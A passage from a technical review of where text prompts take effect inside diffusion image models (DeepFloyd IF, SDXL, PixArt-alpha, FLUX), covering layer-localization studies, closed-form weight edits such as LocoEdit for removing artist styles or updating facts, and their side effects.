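The share of attention that goes to the text depends on the grid size. If all positions had equal scores, 77 text positions would receive 55% of the attention on the 8×8 grid, 23% on the 16×16 grid and 7% on the 32×32 grid. Real scores aren't equal, and training can offset the difference in the number of image positions, but layers can still differ in how strongly they take in the prompt.

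Other U-Nets separate these two jobs. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, a 2026 paper on how diffusion models fill in details the prompt leaves open, summarises earlier work as showing that cross-attention brings in the prompt's content while self-attention deals more with the spatial layout. A DeepFloyd layer does both at once. LocoGen changes only the text part, so an altered prompt can have little effect in a layer where $\beta_i$ is small.

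The original prompt also enters the U-Net through attention pooling, so even when three layers receive "a painting", the pooled summary still includes Van Gogh's name.

The 22 layers belong to the first of DeepFloyd's three stages, which draws the 64-pixel picture. A second-stage configuration on Hugging Face has attention only on its two coarsest levels, which gives 23 layers in total. The later stages may still affect style. Stability AI, which released DeepFloyd, says the models that enlarge the picture are conditioned on text and that a prompt can change the style further at that point. If those stages still receive the Van Gogh prompt, they could restore some of his style, so a test of the first stage should score the 64-pixel picture.

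### A single layer for written words

The best evidence that DeepFloyd can have a stable controlling layer is the 2025 study by Staniszewski and colleagues of written words in SDXL, DeepFloyd IF and Stable Diffusion 3.

The researchers used two sets of 400 prompts each. SimpleBench repeats one sentence, 'A sign that says "…"', with different words in the gap. CreativeBench has more varied scenes, such as flowers in a garden with a word written among them. The altered prompt always changes only the word to be written. The researchers used 100 prompts from each set to choose the layers and the other 300 to test them.

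For each layer in turn, they generated pictures in which that layer alone took in the altered prompt. A text-recognition program then read the pictures, and the researchers compared the result with the new word using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of recognised characters that belong to the word, and recall is the share of the word's characters that the program found. A perfect match scores 1. Unrelated words often share letters, so a picture that still shows the old word scores about 0.2 for the new one. The search kept the layer with the highest average score and any other layer that scored within a set margin of it.

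| | SDXL | DeepFloyd IF | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected layers, as numbered in the study | 55–57 of 70 | 17 of 22 | 10 of 24 |
| Parameters in those layers | 15.7 million (0.61%) | 8.9 million (0.21%) | 4.7 million (0.23%) |
| F1 for the new word, SimpleBench | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| F1 for the new word, CreativeBench | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Separate test: F1 for the old word, before and after the word changes | 0.35 → 0.19 | 0.55 → 0.26 | 0.54 → 0.27 |
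| Separate test: F1 for the new word, before and after the word changes | 0.21 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.23 → 0.33 |
| Similarity to the old scene when word and scene both change | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Similarity to the new scene when word and scene both change | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The last four rows come from a test that combined sentence templates, such as "A book cover with text", with single words. The selected layers received the original prompt, the same template with a new word, or a new template with a new word. All other layers kept the original prompt. In DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion 3, as in SDXL, the word written in the image matched the prompt given to the selected layers, while the scene matched the prompt given to the other layers.

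The transfer was less complete in Stable Diffusion 3 than in the other models. If we take the old word's original score as the best each model can do, the new word's score rose by about 80% of the possible gain in SDXL, 75% in DeepFloyd and 33% in Stable Diffusion 3. The old word had almost disappeared from Stable Diffusion 3's pictures, so many of them probably showed a misspelled word or a mixture of the old and new words.

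SDXL's low scores mostly reflect how poorly it renders text. Changing all 70 layers raised the score for the new word to only 0.34, compared with 0.32 for the three selected layers. Changing layer 55 alone gave 0.20, barely above the 0.19 for no change, so the word in SDXL depends on several neighbouring layers together.

Staniszewski and colleagues number SDXL's layers from 0, so their layers 55–57 are layers 56–58 when counted from 1. These layers are in the third stack of the first up block, directly after the stack that LocoGen and B-LoRA associate with style. DeepFloyd's layer 17 becomes layer 18 if the same convention applies. Either number places it on the 16×16 grid in the up blocks. The parameter count of 8.9 million also points to that grid, because it matches two 2,112 × 2,112 matrices and DeepFloyd's blocks there are 2,112 wide. These dimensions fit the image part of the keys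 and values. The text part would have about 11.9 million parameters, still just 0.28% of the model.

Two more results support the choice of layers. Staniszewski and colleagues trained small corrections in several groups of three adjacent SDXL layers. Training the selected group improved the text in the pictures far more than training the others, and some of the others made it worse. They also used the selected layers to replace swear words in 400 new prompts. In DeepFloyd, giving the cleaned prompt to just one layer lowered the average toxicity of the text in the pictures to 0.018, compared with 0.015 when the whole model received it. Changing one layer also kept the pictures closer to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.61 compared with 0.35 for the whole model, where 1 means identical.

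DeepFloyd therefore has a layer that controls one attribute across hundreds of prompts, which means prompt dependence is not a general property of the model. The averages could hide some words for which another layer works better, but a score of 0.70 on new prompts makes it unlikely that the controlling layer changes with every word.

Stable Diffusion 3 can take in the spelling of a word mainly through one layer, but no single layer controlled the style of the lettering when Staniszewski and colleagues tested handwritten, neon, graffiti and comic text. To change the style, they had to change at least 7 of the 24 layers, and by then the background had changed as well.

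### Does T5 or the mixed attention explain the difference?

Basu and colleagues attribute their failed weight edits in DeepFloyd to the way T5 spreads information over many tokens. That spread is an obvious possible cause here too, but it can't explain LocoGen's result by itself, because LocoGen replaces the vectors of all the tokens in the selected layers. Those layers no longer receive any information from Van Gogh's name, whichever tokens' vectors carried it.

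T5 could also matter because it learned only from text. CLIP learned from pictures too, so its vectors for two painters may already reflect how their paintings look. With T5, DeepFloyd's U-Net has to learn each painter's look from its own training pictures, and it might learn different painters in different layers, though nobody has shown that a text-only encoder has this effect. This would be compatible with a fixed layer for written words, since the prompt contains the spelling of each word and drawing letters is much the same task for every word. Stability AI credits T5 with DeepFloyd's ability to write legibly. *Does FLUX Know What It's Writing?*, by Chang, Feucht and colleagues, found signs of general letter representations in the middle layers of FLUX, which also relies mainly on T5.

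The mixed keys and values could change which layers control the output if the text's share of attention varies with the prompt. A layer might take in different amounts of text for an ocean and for a group of women in a garden. The prompts for written words are much more alike, especially in SimpleBench, so the share may vary less among them.

The mixing affects how well interventions work. Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that reuses attention from another run, scored 0.27 for the new word on SimpleBench when it overwrote DeepFloyd's text and image parts together. A version that overwrote only the text part scored 0.41, and Staniszewski and colleagues' method, which also leaves the image part alone, scored 0.70. LocoGen changes only the text embedding, so it doesn't overwrite the image part. Its result still depends on how much attention the text receives, which neither study reports layer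 by layer.

### Differences between concepts, or too few prompts?

The controlling layers may depend on the prompt in the other models too, but averaging could hide this. Suppose the best starting layer in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 8 for most artists but 10 for a few. The average would still be lowest at layer 8, and the artists who depend on layer 10 would appear only as weaker results. The human ratings are consistent with this possibility, since only 38% of the style changes received a 4 or 5. Researchers have also found differences between artists in PixArt-alpha, a later model that uses T5. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 varies as much, DeepFloyd's dependence on the prompt needs no special explanation.

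The same pattern could appear without any real difference between artists if an attribute is spread over many layers. If Monet's style enters DeepFloyd through seven or eight layers, as the lettering style does in Stable Diffusion 3, changing any three of them would lower the score by a similar amount. Small effects of the scene, the wording or the starting noise could then determine whether layer 12 or layer 16 appears to control the style. One or two prompts per attribute are too few to average out these effects.

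This is the simplest explanation for the style results, because it needs no assumption about T5 or the attention layers. It is less convincing for facts. The layers that control the monarch and those that control the president lie on opposite sides of the middle block, and a recognisable change of face is harder to attribute to a small difference in scores. Still, two offices are too few to establish a rule, and the monarch's picture may change for a reason that has little to do with facts, such as the change from a woman to a man.

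### Experiments that could separate these explanations

The experiment that needs the least compute would repeat LocoGen on the same four prompts with many samples of starting noise. With 20 samples and 20 possible runs of layers, each prompt would need 400 images of 64×64 pixels. The published difference between Monet and Van Gogh would be real if the best run stayed at layers 16–18 for Monet and 12–14 for Van Gogh, but it would mean little if Monet's best run varied widely between samples.

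The next step would be to combine every artist with every scene, including an ocean in Van Gogh's style and women in a garden in Monet's. If the controlling layers depended on the artist, that would support the idea that different layers control different concepts. If they depended on the scene instead, the artist's name would have little effect on them.

Running the same analysis prompt by prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL would show whether DeepFloyd is the exception. This may not require generating new images, since LocoGen computes a score for each prompt before averaging.

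Separating the effect of T5 from that of the mixed keys and values requires models that have only one of them. PixArt-alpha combines T5 with ordinary cross-attention. Kandinsky 2.1 has the same type of attention block as DeepFloyd but uses a different text encoder, since its configuration on Hugging Face lists text vectors of 1,024 numbers instead of 4,096. If its controlling layers also changed with the prompt, T5 could not be the only cause. The configuration also lists an input that combines text and image information, which the experimenter would have to hold constant. Within DeepFloyd, recording $\beta_i$ for each layer and prompt would test the mixed attention directly. If it is responsible, the Monet prompt should receive an unusually large share of attention in layers 16–18, and the Van Gogh prompt in layers 12–14.

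## Do later models with T5 or similar encoders also have a few controlling layers?

In PixArt-alpha, a 2023 model, a few layers control style for most artists. Like DeepFloyd IF, it encodes the prompt with T5, but it passes the encoded prompt to the image through ordinary cross-attention layers. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei and colleagues (2025) withheld artists' names from only four of its 28 blocks, and the pictures lost the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists the model could imitate. Removing the style of Van Gogh, the standard example in this literature, took about 12 blocks.

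### How the newer models take in the prompt

PixArt-alpha, SANA and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer, a stack of similar blocks that all work on the same grid. Grid resolution therefore can't explain any difference in the blocks' roles, though it might in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where some layers work on a coarser grid than others.

Each block of PixArt-alpha has a cross-attention layer, and all of these layers receive the same text embedding. SANA, from 2024, works the same way but uses Gemma, a Google language model, as its text encoder. Kaplan and colleagues found that in Gemma, as in T5, most words and phrases (over 89%) have at least one token that can produce the whole item by itself. The decisive token is consistently the last one, because Gemma, like CLIP, uses causal attention. In PixArt-alpha and SANA, an experimenter can give any block a different text embedding, as LocoGen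 does in Stable Diffusion.

FLUX, also from 2024, uses joint attention. *SHIFT* (2026) describes two routes by which the prompt enters the model. T5's vectors enter as tokens, which attention processes together with the image tokens, and a single summary vector from CLIP adjusts the computation inside the blocks. According to *RT-Lynx* (2026), FLUX.1 has 19 dual-stream blocks, which keep text and image in separate streams, and 38 single-stream blocks, which process both together.

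Joint attention in FLUX, as in Stable Diffusion 3, changes the text representation from block to block, so experimenters use a form of patching. They run FLUX on the altered prompt, store the text representation that enters each block, and use it to replace the original prompt's representation in the blocks they are testing.

This intervention isolates the effect of the text less well than LocoGen's does. During the stored run, the text tokens attended to that run's image, so they can carry information about the image as well as the words. A change in the result may therefore come partly from that image.

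### Ranking blocks by what they take from the text

LocoGen generates pictures for every possible run of layers. Zarei and colleagues instead measure how much each block takes from a concept's tokens while the model generates ordinary pictures of that concept. Attention in each block runs in several parallel heads, each with its own weights. For text token $j$ and image position $i$, the attention contribution is

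$$\text{contribution}_{ij} = \left\|\, \sum_{n=1}^{H} a^{(n)}_{ij}\, v^{(n)}_j\, W^{(n)}_O \,\right\|_2$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads, $a^{(n)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to token $j$ in head $n$, $v^{(n)}_j$ is the token's value vector, and $W^{(n)}_O$ is the matrix that turns the head's result into part of the block's output. The double bars denote the length of the summed vector. A token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little, because its value vectors are short or the heads cancel each other out. The attention studies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 measured only attention weights, so they could not detect this.

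Averaging the contributions of a concept's tokens gives one number per block, and the $K$ blocks with the highest numbers become the candidates. Zarei and colleagues then give those blocks a neutral prompt that omits the concept, while the other blocks keep the original prompt. This check is needed because the ranking shows only where information enters the image, not whether the image depends on it there. For style, the check tests whether the artist's style depends on the selected layers receiving the artist's name, as LocoGen does.

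The prompts come from LocK, a dataset that Zarei and colleagues built for this purpose. It covers 1,108 artists, as well as celebrities, places, copyrighted characters, animals and safety-related content. LocoGen's published examples cover only a handful of artists, characters and offices.

### Most artists need few blocks, but Van Gogh needs many

PixArt-alpha produced a recognisable style for only 156 of the 1,108 artists. When each artist's top four blocks received the neutral prompt, 32 of those 156 styles remained recognisable, so the 80% figure is the share of the 156 that did not. Four of 28 blocks is 14%, close to the proportion LocoGen selects in Stable Diffusion 1.5 (two of 16 layers).

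However, the ranking is specific to each concept, so the four blocks for one artist may differ from the four for another. The result shows that a few blocks control most artists' styles, but not that PixArt-alpha has one location for style in general.

Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's around 12, or 43% of the network. Both are therefore among the minority of painters whose style remains when only four blocks are changed. According to Zarei and colleagues, more detailed styles tend to need more blocks.

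The difference between artists could also partly reflect how well the model learned each one. Any count of recognisable styles needs a cut-off, and a style that the model barely imitates well enough will fall below it after a small change. Van Gogh's style probably starts far above the cut-off, so it can weaken a lot and still count as present. If so, 80% overstates how concentrated a strongly learned style is. This matters for LocoGen too, because its examples rely on Van Gogh, Monet and other famous painters, who may not be typical.

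Concepts in FLUX also differ in how many blocks they depend on. Zarei and colleagues found that copyrighted characters depend on a few, while animals depend on many. LocoGen's object prompts include both characters (Snoopy, R2-D2 and Nemo) and an ordinary cat. If the older models resemble FLUX in this respect, a single location for "objects" would be more accurate for the characters than for the cat.

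### What the ranking saves and what it misses

Zarei and colleagues compared their ranking with an exhaustive search over adjacent blocks, which is essentially LocoGen's procedure. Both methods selected six blocks, and a larger fall in either score means that the neutral prompt removed more of the style:

| Method | Fall in CLIP-Score | Fall in style similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search over adjacent blocks | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |
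| Ranking by attention contribution | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |

The ranking achieved 84% of the exhaustive search's effect on the CLIP-Score and 86% of its effect on style similarity. The exhaustive search took about 28 times as long because it generates a new set of pictures for every candidate run. The ranking is the sensible choice for suppressing hundreds of artists, but the loss of about 15% is harder to accept for a claim about exactly which layers control a style. In that case, the ranking would be better used to shorten the list of candidates before testing them.

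The ranking did worse than the exhaustive search, even though it could pick any six blocks and the search could pick only adjacent ones. Restricting the search to adjacent blocks therefore seems to do less harm than relying on attention contribution, which measures how much a block adds to the image but not what later blocks do with it. A better set than either method found may exist, because there are 376,740 ways to choose six blocks from 28 and each method tests only a tiny fraction of them.

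### Objects and colours in FLUX

*SplitFlux* (November 2025) reports the sharpest division between blocks in any of these models. The experimenters ran FLUX on two prompts side by side and fed the text representations into a third copy of the model, which used the second prompt's text in one range of blocks. ChatGPT wrote ten pairs of prompts for content and ten for style, and each pair produced ten pictures from different noise samples.

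| Blocks given the second prompt | Number of blocks | Content changed | "Style" changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 (all dual-stream) | 19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20–57 (all single-stream) | 38 | 100% | 100% |
| 20–29 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 28 | 0% | 95% |

The content prompts replace one object with another, for example by changing the noun after "a photo of a". The style prompts change only an object's colour, so the experiment identifies the layers that control colour, and an artist's style might behave differently. The results partly agree with those from the mixed prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where a limited group of layers also controlled the object but colour needed many more.

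The object range covers 10 of the 57 blocks, a fairly small share, but the colour range covers 28, about half the network. The experimenters didn't narrow either range further, so a few blocks within each might be enough. The new object appeared even though the remaining blocks still received the name of a different one, which made this test stricter than LocoGen's test for facts.

Later training experiments in the same study show that the boundary is less sharp than the percentages suggest. The experimenters trained small corrections to reproduce the content and style of single pictures. Combining the content corrections with those from blocks 30–32 preserved the subject better but also brought in more of the original style. When they extended their special treatment of the boundary from blocks 30–31 to blocks 30–35, fewer blocks were free to learn style, and one measure of style similarity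 fell from 0.370 to 0.307. These pictures had real artistic styles, so the result is some evidence that an artist's style also depends on this part of FLUX. As with B-LoRA, however, the evidence comes from training and not from the unmodified model.

The result for blocks 1–19 shows only that using the second prompt in the dual-stream blocks isn't enough to change the picture when the 38 later blocks still receive the original one. The later blocks may undo the changes that the earlier ones began. The dual-stream blocks could still be necessary, and evidence from 2026 suggests that they are.

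### Results from 2026

In *TexTailor*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested single blocks in three models with joint attention: FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image. Qwen-Image has 60 blocks and encodes the prompt with Qwen2.5-VL, which was trained on both text and images. The researchers removed each block, replaced its text representation with zeros, or doubled that representation. They used 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relations, with five noise samples each, and a vision-language model judged the images.

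Replacing the text with zeros did the most damage in roughly the first 20 blocks. In FLUX, it did more damage in the dual-stream blocks than in the single-stream ones, which seems to contradict the 0% in *SplitFlux*. The two results can both hold if FLUX needs usable text in its early blocks but later blocks determine which object appears. Zeros are also an unnatural input and can disrupt a block in ways that another prompt would not.

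Li, Yang and colleagues also found that changing the same blocks affected colour, shape and spatial relations similarly, whereas *SplitFlux* separates objects from colours completely. The scoring may explain much of this disagreement. In *TexTailor*, a colour counts as wrong if the object isn't visible, so a block that matters only for objects also lowers the colour score. The prompt swaps in *SplitFlux* don't have this problem, so they are better evidence on whether two attributes depend on different blocks.

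Unlike in the other two models, blanking the text in Qwen-Image mattered mainly in the first and last few blocks. The model recovered from changes to its middle blocks, so testing one block at a time could miss attributes that several middle blocks control together.

For styles and faces, the most relevant 2026 study is *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* by Li, Wang and colleagues. They added random noise to the output of one block at a time in a 24-block version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses T5 and two CLIP encoders. Noise in the early blocks made the picture unrecognisable, and noise in the late blocks changed only fine details. Noise in the middle blocks altered the swirls of a starry sky in one example and Taylor Swift's face in another.

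A style and a person's identity thus seem to depend on the same part of the model, much as style and facts share layers in SDXL. But the published evidence is a set of example pictures, and noise damages everything a block produces, including what doesn't come from the prompt. Attention maps give some independent support, since the words "Taylor Swift" matched her face only in the middle blocks.

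Li, Wang and colleagues used this finding to suppress people and styles. They computed the difference between the text representations of an unwanted concept and a harmless one in one middle block, then added it to the text representations in a series of early and middle blocks. A celebrity detector's score fell from 0.602 to 0.020. This shows that changing the text representations is enough to remove a person, but not that changing them in the middle blocks alone would be enough.

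Blocks also differ greatly in importance in models with joint attention, but results from one model don't transfer directly to another, so each model needs its own search. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) weakened one component of the activations in single blocks to make pictures more varied. The effect depended on the block in both Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, but the links between blocks and attributes did not match exactly between the two models. In FLUX, the changes showed most in texture and colour. *Seg4Diff* (2025) likewise found that disturbing the attention between image and text in certain blocks made pictures no longer match their prompts, while disturbing it in other blocks had little effect.

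### What remains of the T5 explanation?

In PixArt-alpha, which uses T5 with ordinary cross-attention, four blocks were enough to control most artists' styles. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that T5 spreads information too widely for any small group of layers to control a style. FLUX also relies mainly on T5, and ten of its blocks determine the object. In Stable Diffusion 3, which includes T5, a single layer largely controls the spelling of written words.

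These comparisons don't settle whether T5 makes localization somewhat worse, because no one has trained PixArt-alpha with CLIP and repeated the test on artists. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) made this kind of comparison for a much simpler task in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*. They trained small models with PixArt's design to draw two coloured shapes in a given arrangement, such as a red square above a blue circle. The models differed only in their text encoder, which was T5, CLIP or a table of random vectors, one for each token.

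With random vectors, one attention head read the word for the spatial relation and another read the shape. With T5, the model took the relation mainly from the second shape's token, which contained information about it from the rest of the sentence. The CLIP version also relied mainly on the second shape's token, and in both versions one or two heads translated the relation into positions. This similarity suggests that T5's mixing of tokens did not blur localization. Disabling both heads found in the CLIP version left the shapes in random arrangements.

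Wang and colleagues found that models with T5 were more sensitive to small changes in wording than models with CLIP. In the larger models, inserting "the" before the second object lowered the accuracy of the spatial relation from 81% to 50% with T5, but barely changed it with CLIP (76% to 78%). The same head still handled the relation, but the extra word shifted the T5 vector of the second shape, so the head produced a distorted map of where the objects should go.

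This could be relevant to DeepFloyd, whose published prompts for Monet and Van Gogh differ in wording as well as in artist. But arranging two shapes is a very different task from imitating a painter, and the finding may not hold in larger models even for the same task. Wang and colleagues examined one prompt in PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained successor to PixArt-alpha, and found most of the spatial information in the relation word itself.

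The variation between artists in PixArt-alpha only partly resembles DeepFloyd's. Artists in PixArt-alpha differ in how many blocks their style needs, whereas Basu and colleagues always used three layers in DeepFloyd and found that the location of those layers changed between artists. Still, Van Gogh's style needs 12 blocks in PixArt-alpha, which lends some support to the simplest explanation for DeepFloyd's style results, that when a style is spread over many layers, no three consecutive layers are clearly the best.

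PixArt-alpha would be a good model for testing this idea. An experimenter could run LocoGen with a width of three on a style that needs four blocks or fewer and on Van Gogh's style, using many scenes for each. If the idea is right, LocoGen should select the same blocks across scenes for the concentrated style and different blocks from scene to scene for Van Gogh's. If the blocks stayed the same across scenes for Van Gogh's style too, a widely distributed style would be a poor explanation for the DeepFloyd result, and DeepFloyd's mixed text and image attention would become the more likely cause.

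## Does rewriting the weights of these layers remove the style or update the fact?

In Stable Diffusion, OpenJourney and SDXL, rewriting the key and value matrices of the controlling layers can weaken an artist's style, change a trademarked character and update an office-holder. In DeepFloyd IF, the same kind of edit ruins the picture. Basu and colleagues call their method LocoEdit. It changes the model once, whereas LocoGen needs a second prompt for every image. After an edit to remove Van Gogh's style, the prompt "A house in the style of Van Gogh" should produce a house without his brushwork.

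### Why editing is a further test

Even if a layer passes on a cue, changing its weights may not be a good way to change the model's behaviour. The word "Gogh" goes through the same key and value matrices as every other word, so a change that removes Van Gogh's style could also affect "house" or "dog".

Research on language models gives another reason for caution. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used 652 facts GPT-J had learned to compare how strongly causal tracing linked a fact to each layer with how well an edit there replaced the fact. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual place to edit, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible change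 at every tested layer except the last.

Hase and colleagues point out that edits elsewhere in the network might produce the same change in behaviour. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the edited layers are special, and it needs to be compared with edits at other layers.

LocoGen searches for layers by changing the input to their key and value matrices, and LocoEdit rewrites those same matrices. LocoEdit is therefore more closely tied to its search method than the GPT-J edits were to causal tracing.

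### The least-squares problem

LocoEdit starts with $N$ pairs of original and altered prompts, such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh" and "A house in the style of a painting". It takes the text embedding vector for the last token of the subject ("Gogh") in each original prompt, and the corresponding vector in the altered prompt. Stacking these vectors as rows gives two matrices, $X_o$ for the original prompts and $X_t$ for the altered ones.

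Let $\hat{W}$ be the old key matrix of a selected layer and $W$ the new one. After the edit, the original token should produce the key that the altered token produced before, so $X_oW$ should be close to $X_t\hat{W}$. The new matrix should also stay close to the old one, because every other prompt depends on it. LocoEdit balances these two aims:

$$\min_W \; \|X_oW - X_t\hat{W}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - \hat{W}\|^2$$

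The second term is the regularizer. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights closer to their original values and makes the edit weaker. Basu and colleagues set it to 0.01 for every model because this gave the best edits.

The expression is quadratic in $W$, so it has one minimum, where its derivative is zero:

$$X_o^T(X_oW - X_t\hat{W}) + \lambda(W - \hat{W}) = 0$$

Collecting the terms with $W$ on one side gives the solution:

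$$W = (X_o^TX_o + \lambda I)^{-1}(X_o^TX_t\hat{W} + \lambda\hat{W})$$

The value matrix has the same solution, with the old value matrix as $\hat{W}$. An edit requires no training. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, where two layers control each attribute, it replaces four matrices.

The published derivation contains two misprints. Basu and colleagues define a term $Y_{\text{orig}} = X_oW$, from the original prompts and the new weights, but their solution uses a term $Y_{\text{target}}$ that they never define. It must be $X_t\hat{W}$, the output of the old weights for the altered prompts, because using $X_oW$ would put the unknown matrix on both sides of the equation. Their solution also has $\lambda_1$ in one place instead of $\lambda_K$, the regularizer for the keys. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, which tests LocoEdit on newer models, gives the solution with the correct target.

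Factoring out $\hat{W}$ shows how the edit relates to LocoGen:

$$W = T\hat{W}, \qquad T = (X_o^TX_o + \lambda I)^{-1}(X_o^TX_t + \lambda I)$$

The matrix $T$ depends only on the text vectors and $\lambda$, so it is the same for the keys and values of every selected layer. For a text embedding $c$, an edited layer computes $cW = (cT)\hat{W}$, which is what the old layer would have computed from $cT$. LocoEdit in effect gives the selected layers $cT$, an approximation of the altered embedding $c'$ that LocoGen gives them, but the change is stored in the model's weights.

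The approximation has two weaknesses. LocoEdit fits $T$ to only one token per prompt, so $T$ may not map the other tokens to their counterparts in the altered prompt. The new weights also apply to every prompt, including the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance, which LocoGen does not change.

### A small example

Suppose each token vector has only two numbers and the key matrix has a single column. The original token is $(1, 0)$, the target token is $(0, 1)$ and the old weights are $(3, 1)$. Before the edit, the original token produces 3 and the target token produces 1. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the solution is

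$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1.01 & 0\\ 0 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\left[\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + 0.01\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}1.03/1.01\\ 0.01/0.01\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.02\\ 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The original token now produces 1.02, almost the same as the target token. The second weight is still 1, so the target token produces the same output as before. With $\lambda = 1$ the new weights would be $(2, 1)$, and the edit would go only halfway. With $\lambda = 0$ the first matrix would have no inverse. The same problem would arise in a real model, because a few prompts can't determine a matrix for vectors of 768 numbers.

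Most tokens lie between these two extremes. The token $(0.6, 0.8)$, for example, produced 2.6 before the edit and produces 1.41 afterwards, although nobody meant to change it. For a single pair of prompts with token vectors $x_o$ and $x_t$, the output for any token $c$ becomes

$$cW = c\hat{W} + \frac{c \cdot x_o}{\|x_o\|^2 + \lambda}\,(x_t - x_o)\hat{W}$$

The more a token's vector overlaps with that of "Gogh", the more the edit changes that token's output. Only tokens whose vectors are perpendicular to that of "Gogh" are unaffected. This overlap causes side effects, but it may also help the edit. In CLIP, the end marker and the padding also encode the artist's name, and LocoEdit doesn't map them directly. If their vectors overlap with that of "Gogh", the edit changes their outputs too.

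### Results in four models

Basu and colleagues applied LocoEdit to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney and SDXL. They report CLIP-Scores in bar charts, with example pictures. The scores for style and objects fell in all four models, as intended, because a lower score means the image matches the original prompt less closely. The style score fell more in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney than in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. For facts, the match with the correct office-holder rose by a similar amount in all four models.

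In the example pictures, Van Gogh's brushstrokes disappear, and in some images from OpenJourney, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, the patterns in the sky disappear too.

Human raters also found LocoGen's prompt swaps more effective in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney than in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, though the comparison is rough because their ratings combined all three attributes. An edit that imitates the swap is unlikely to remove much more than the swap does, so the weaker style edits in those two models may reflect the limited influence of the selected layers rather than a failure of the least-squares method. In SDXL, the separate summary vector also still contains Van Gogh's name.

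For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Basu and colleagues compared LocoEdit with three earlier methods:

- DiffQuickFix makes a closed-form edit to the first self-attention layer of the text encoder, the single causal state that tracing had found there.
- Concept Ablation fine-tunes the model to remove a concept.
- Concept erasing fine-tunes the U-Net until prompts with the concept lead to roughly the same result as an empty prompt.

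LocoEdit did about as well as these methods on style, better on facts and slightly worse on objects. The comparison on facts includes only DiffQuickFix, because the other two methods don't update facts. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, DiffQuickFix failed in examples with the British monarch and the US president, and LocoEdit worked better in them.

Basu and colleagues attribute the weaker object result to LocoEdit changing only some of a character's features. If Snoopy turns into an ordinary dog, the picture still matches the word "Snoopy" to some extent, but the trademarked features are gone, which would be enough for a copyright holder. The remaining match also makes it hard to tell from the CLIP-Score whether an edit had this limited aim or partly failed.

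DiffQuickFix changes the text that reaches all 16 cross-attention layers, while LocoEdit changes how two of those layers process it. If both weaken a style by a similar amount, the other 14 layers probably add little to it. This would be consistent with LocoGen's finding that changing more layers hardly lowered the score further.

Closed-form editing is also much faster than fine-tuning. Basu and colleagues reported in 2023 that DiffQuickFix edits a concept in under a second, about 1,000 times faster than the fine-tuning methods. In the newer models tested in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, LocoEdit took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per concept, after a two-to-seven-minute search for the layers in each model.

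### Side effects on other prompts

To check for side effects, Basu and colleagues (2024) wrote 320 ordinary prompts, combining 80 objects from the MS-COCO image collection with four places: a beach, a forest, a city and a house. They measured how well the images matched these prompts before and after an edit:

| Edit | CLIP-Score before | After LocoEdit | After DiffQuickFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 30.04 | 29.99 | 29.61 |
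| Object | 30.04 | 29.40 | 29.32 |

LocoEdit's style edit had almost no effect on these prompts. The object edit lowered the score by 0.64, about 13 times as much as the style edit and nearly as much as DiffQuickFix. Prompts that name a cat can explain only part of this drop. Some loss is expected on them because one of the edits turns cats into dogs, and cats are one of MS-COCO's 80 object categories. If the 320 prompts are spread evenly across those categories, four of them name a cat, and even if all four had scored zero, the average would have fallen by less than 0.4.

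The object edit must therefore have affected other objects too. This makes sense if the same layers take in "snoopy", "horse" and "bicycle", and the vectors for these words overlap. The 320 prompts are an easier test for the style edit because none of them includes a style. Prompts for Monet or Cézanne would better test whether removing Van Gogh's style harms those of other painters.

### Are the selected layers better than others?

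Basu and colleagues say that editing the selected layers works better than editing all the layers. Their evidence is a few example pictures, in which editing every layer sometimes failed to produce the right object or person. They give no scores for this comparison. They also report no edits to other groups of layers of the same size, such as layers 12 and 13 of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The results from GPT-J make that the comparison we most want to see.

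Staniszewski and colleagues compared training selected layers of SDXL with training all of them to improve the text in its images. They used 74,285 pictures to train small corrections, once in the three cross-attention layers that control text and once in all the cross-attention layers. Training all the layers improved the text faster at first, but after 20 epochs (passes through the training pictures) the model began to overfit and its images became much less varied. Training only the three layers improved the text steadily and gave better results in the end. The smaller number of trainable weights could explain the reduced overfitting, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the location of the layers mattered. The experiment also trained the model to do something better, and removing a style may be different.

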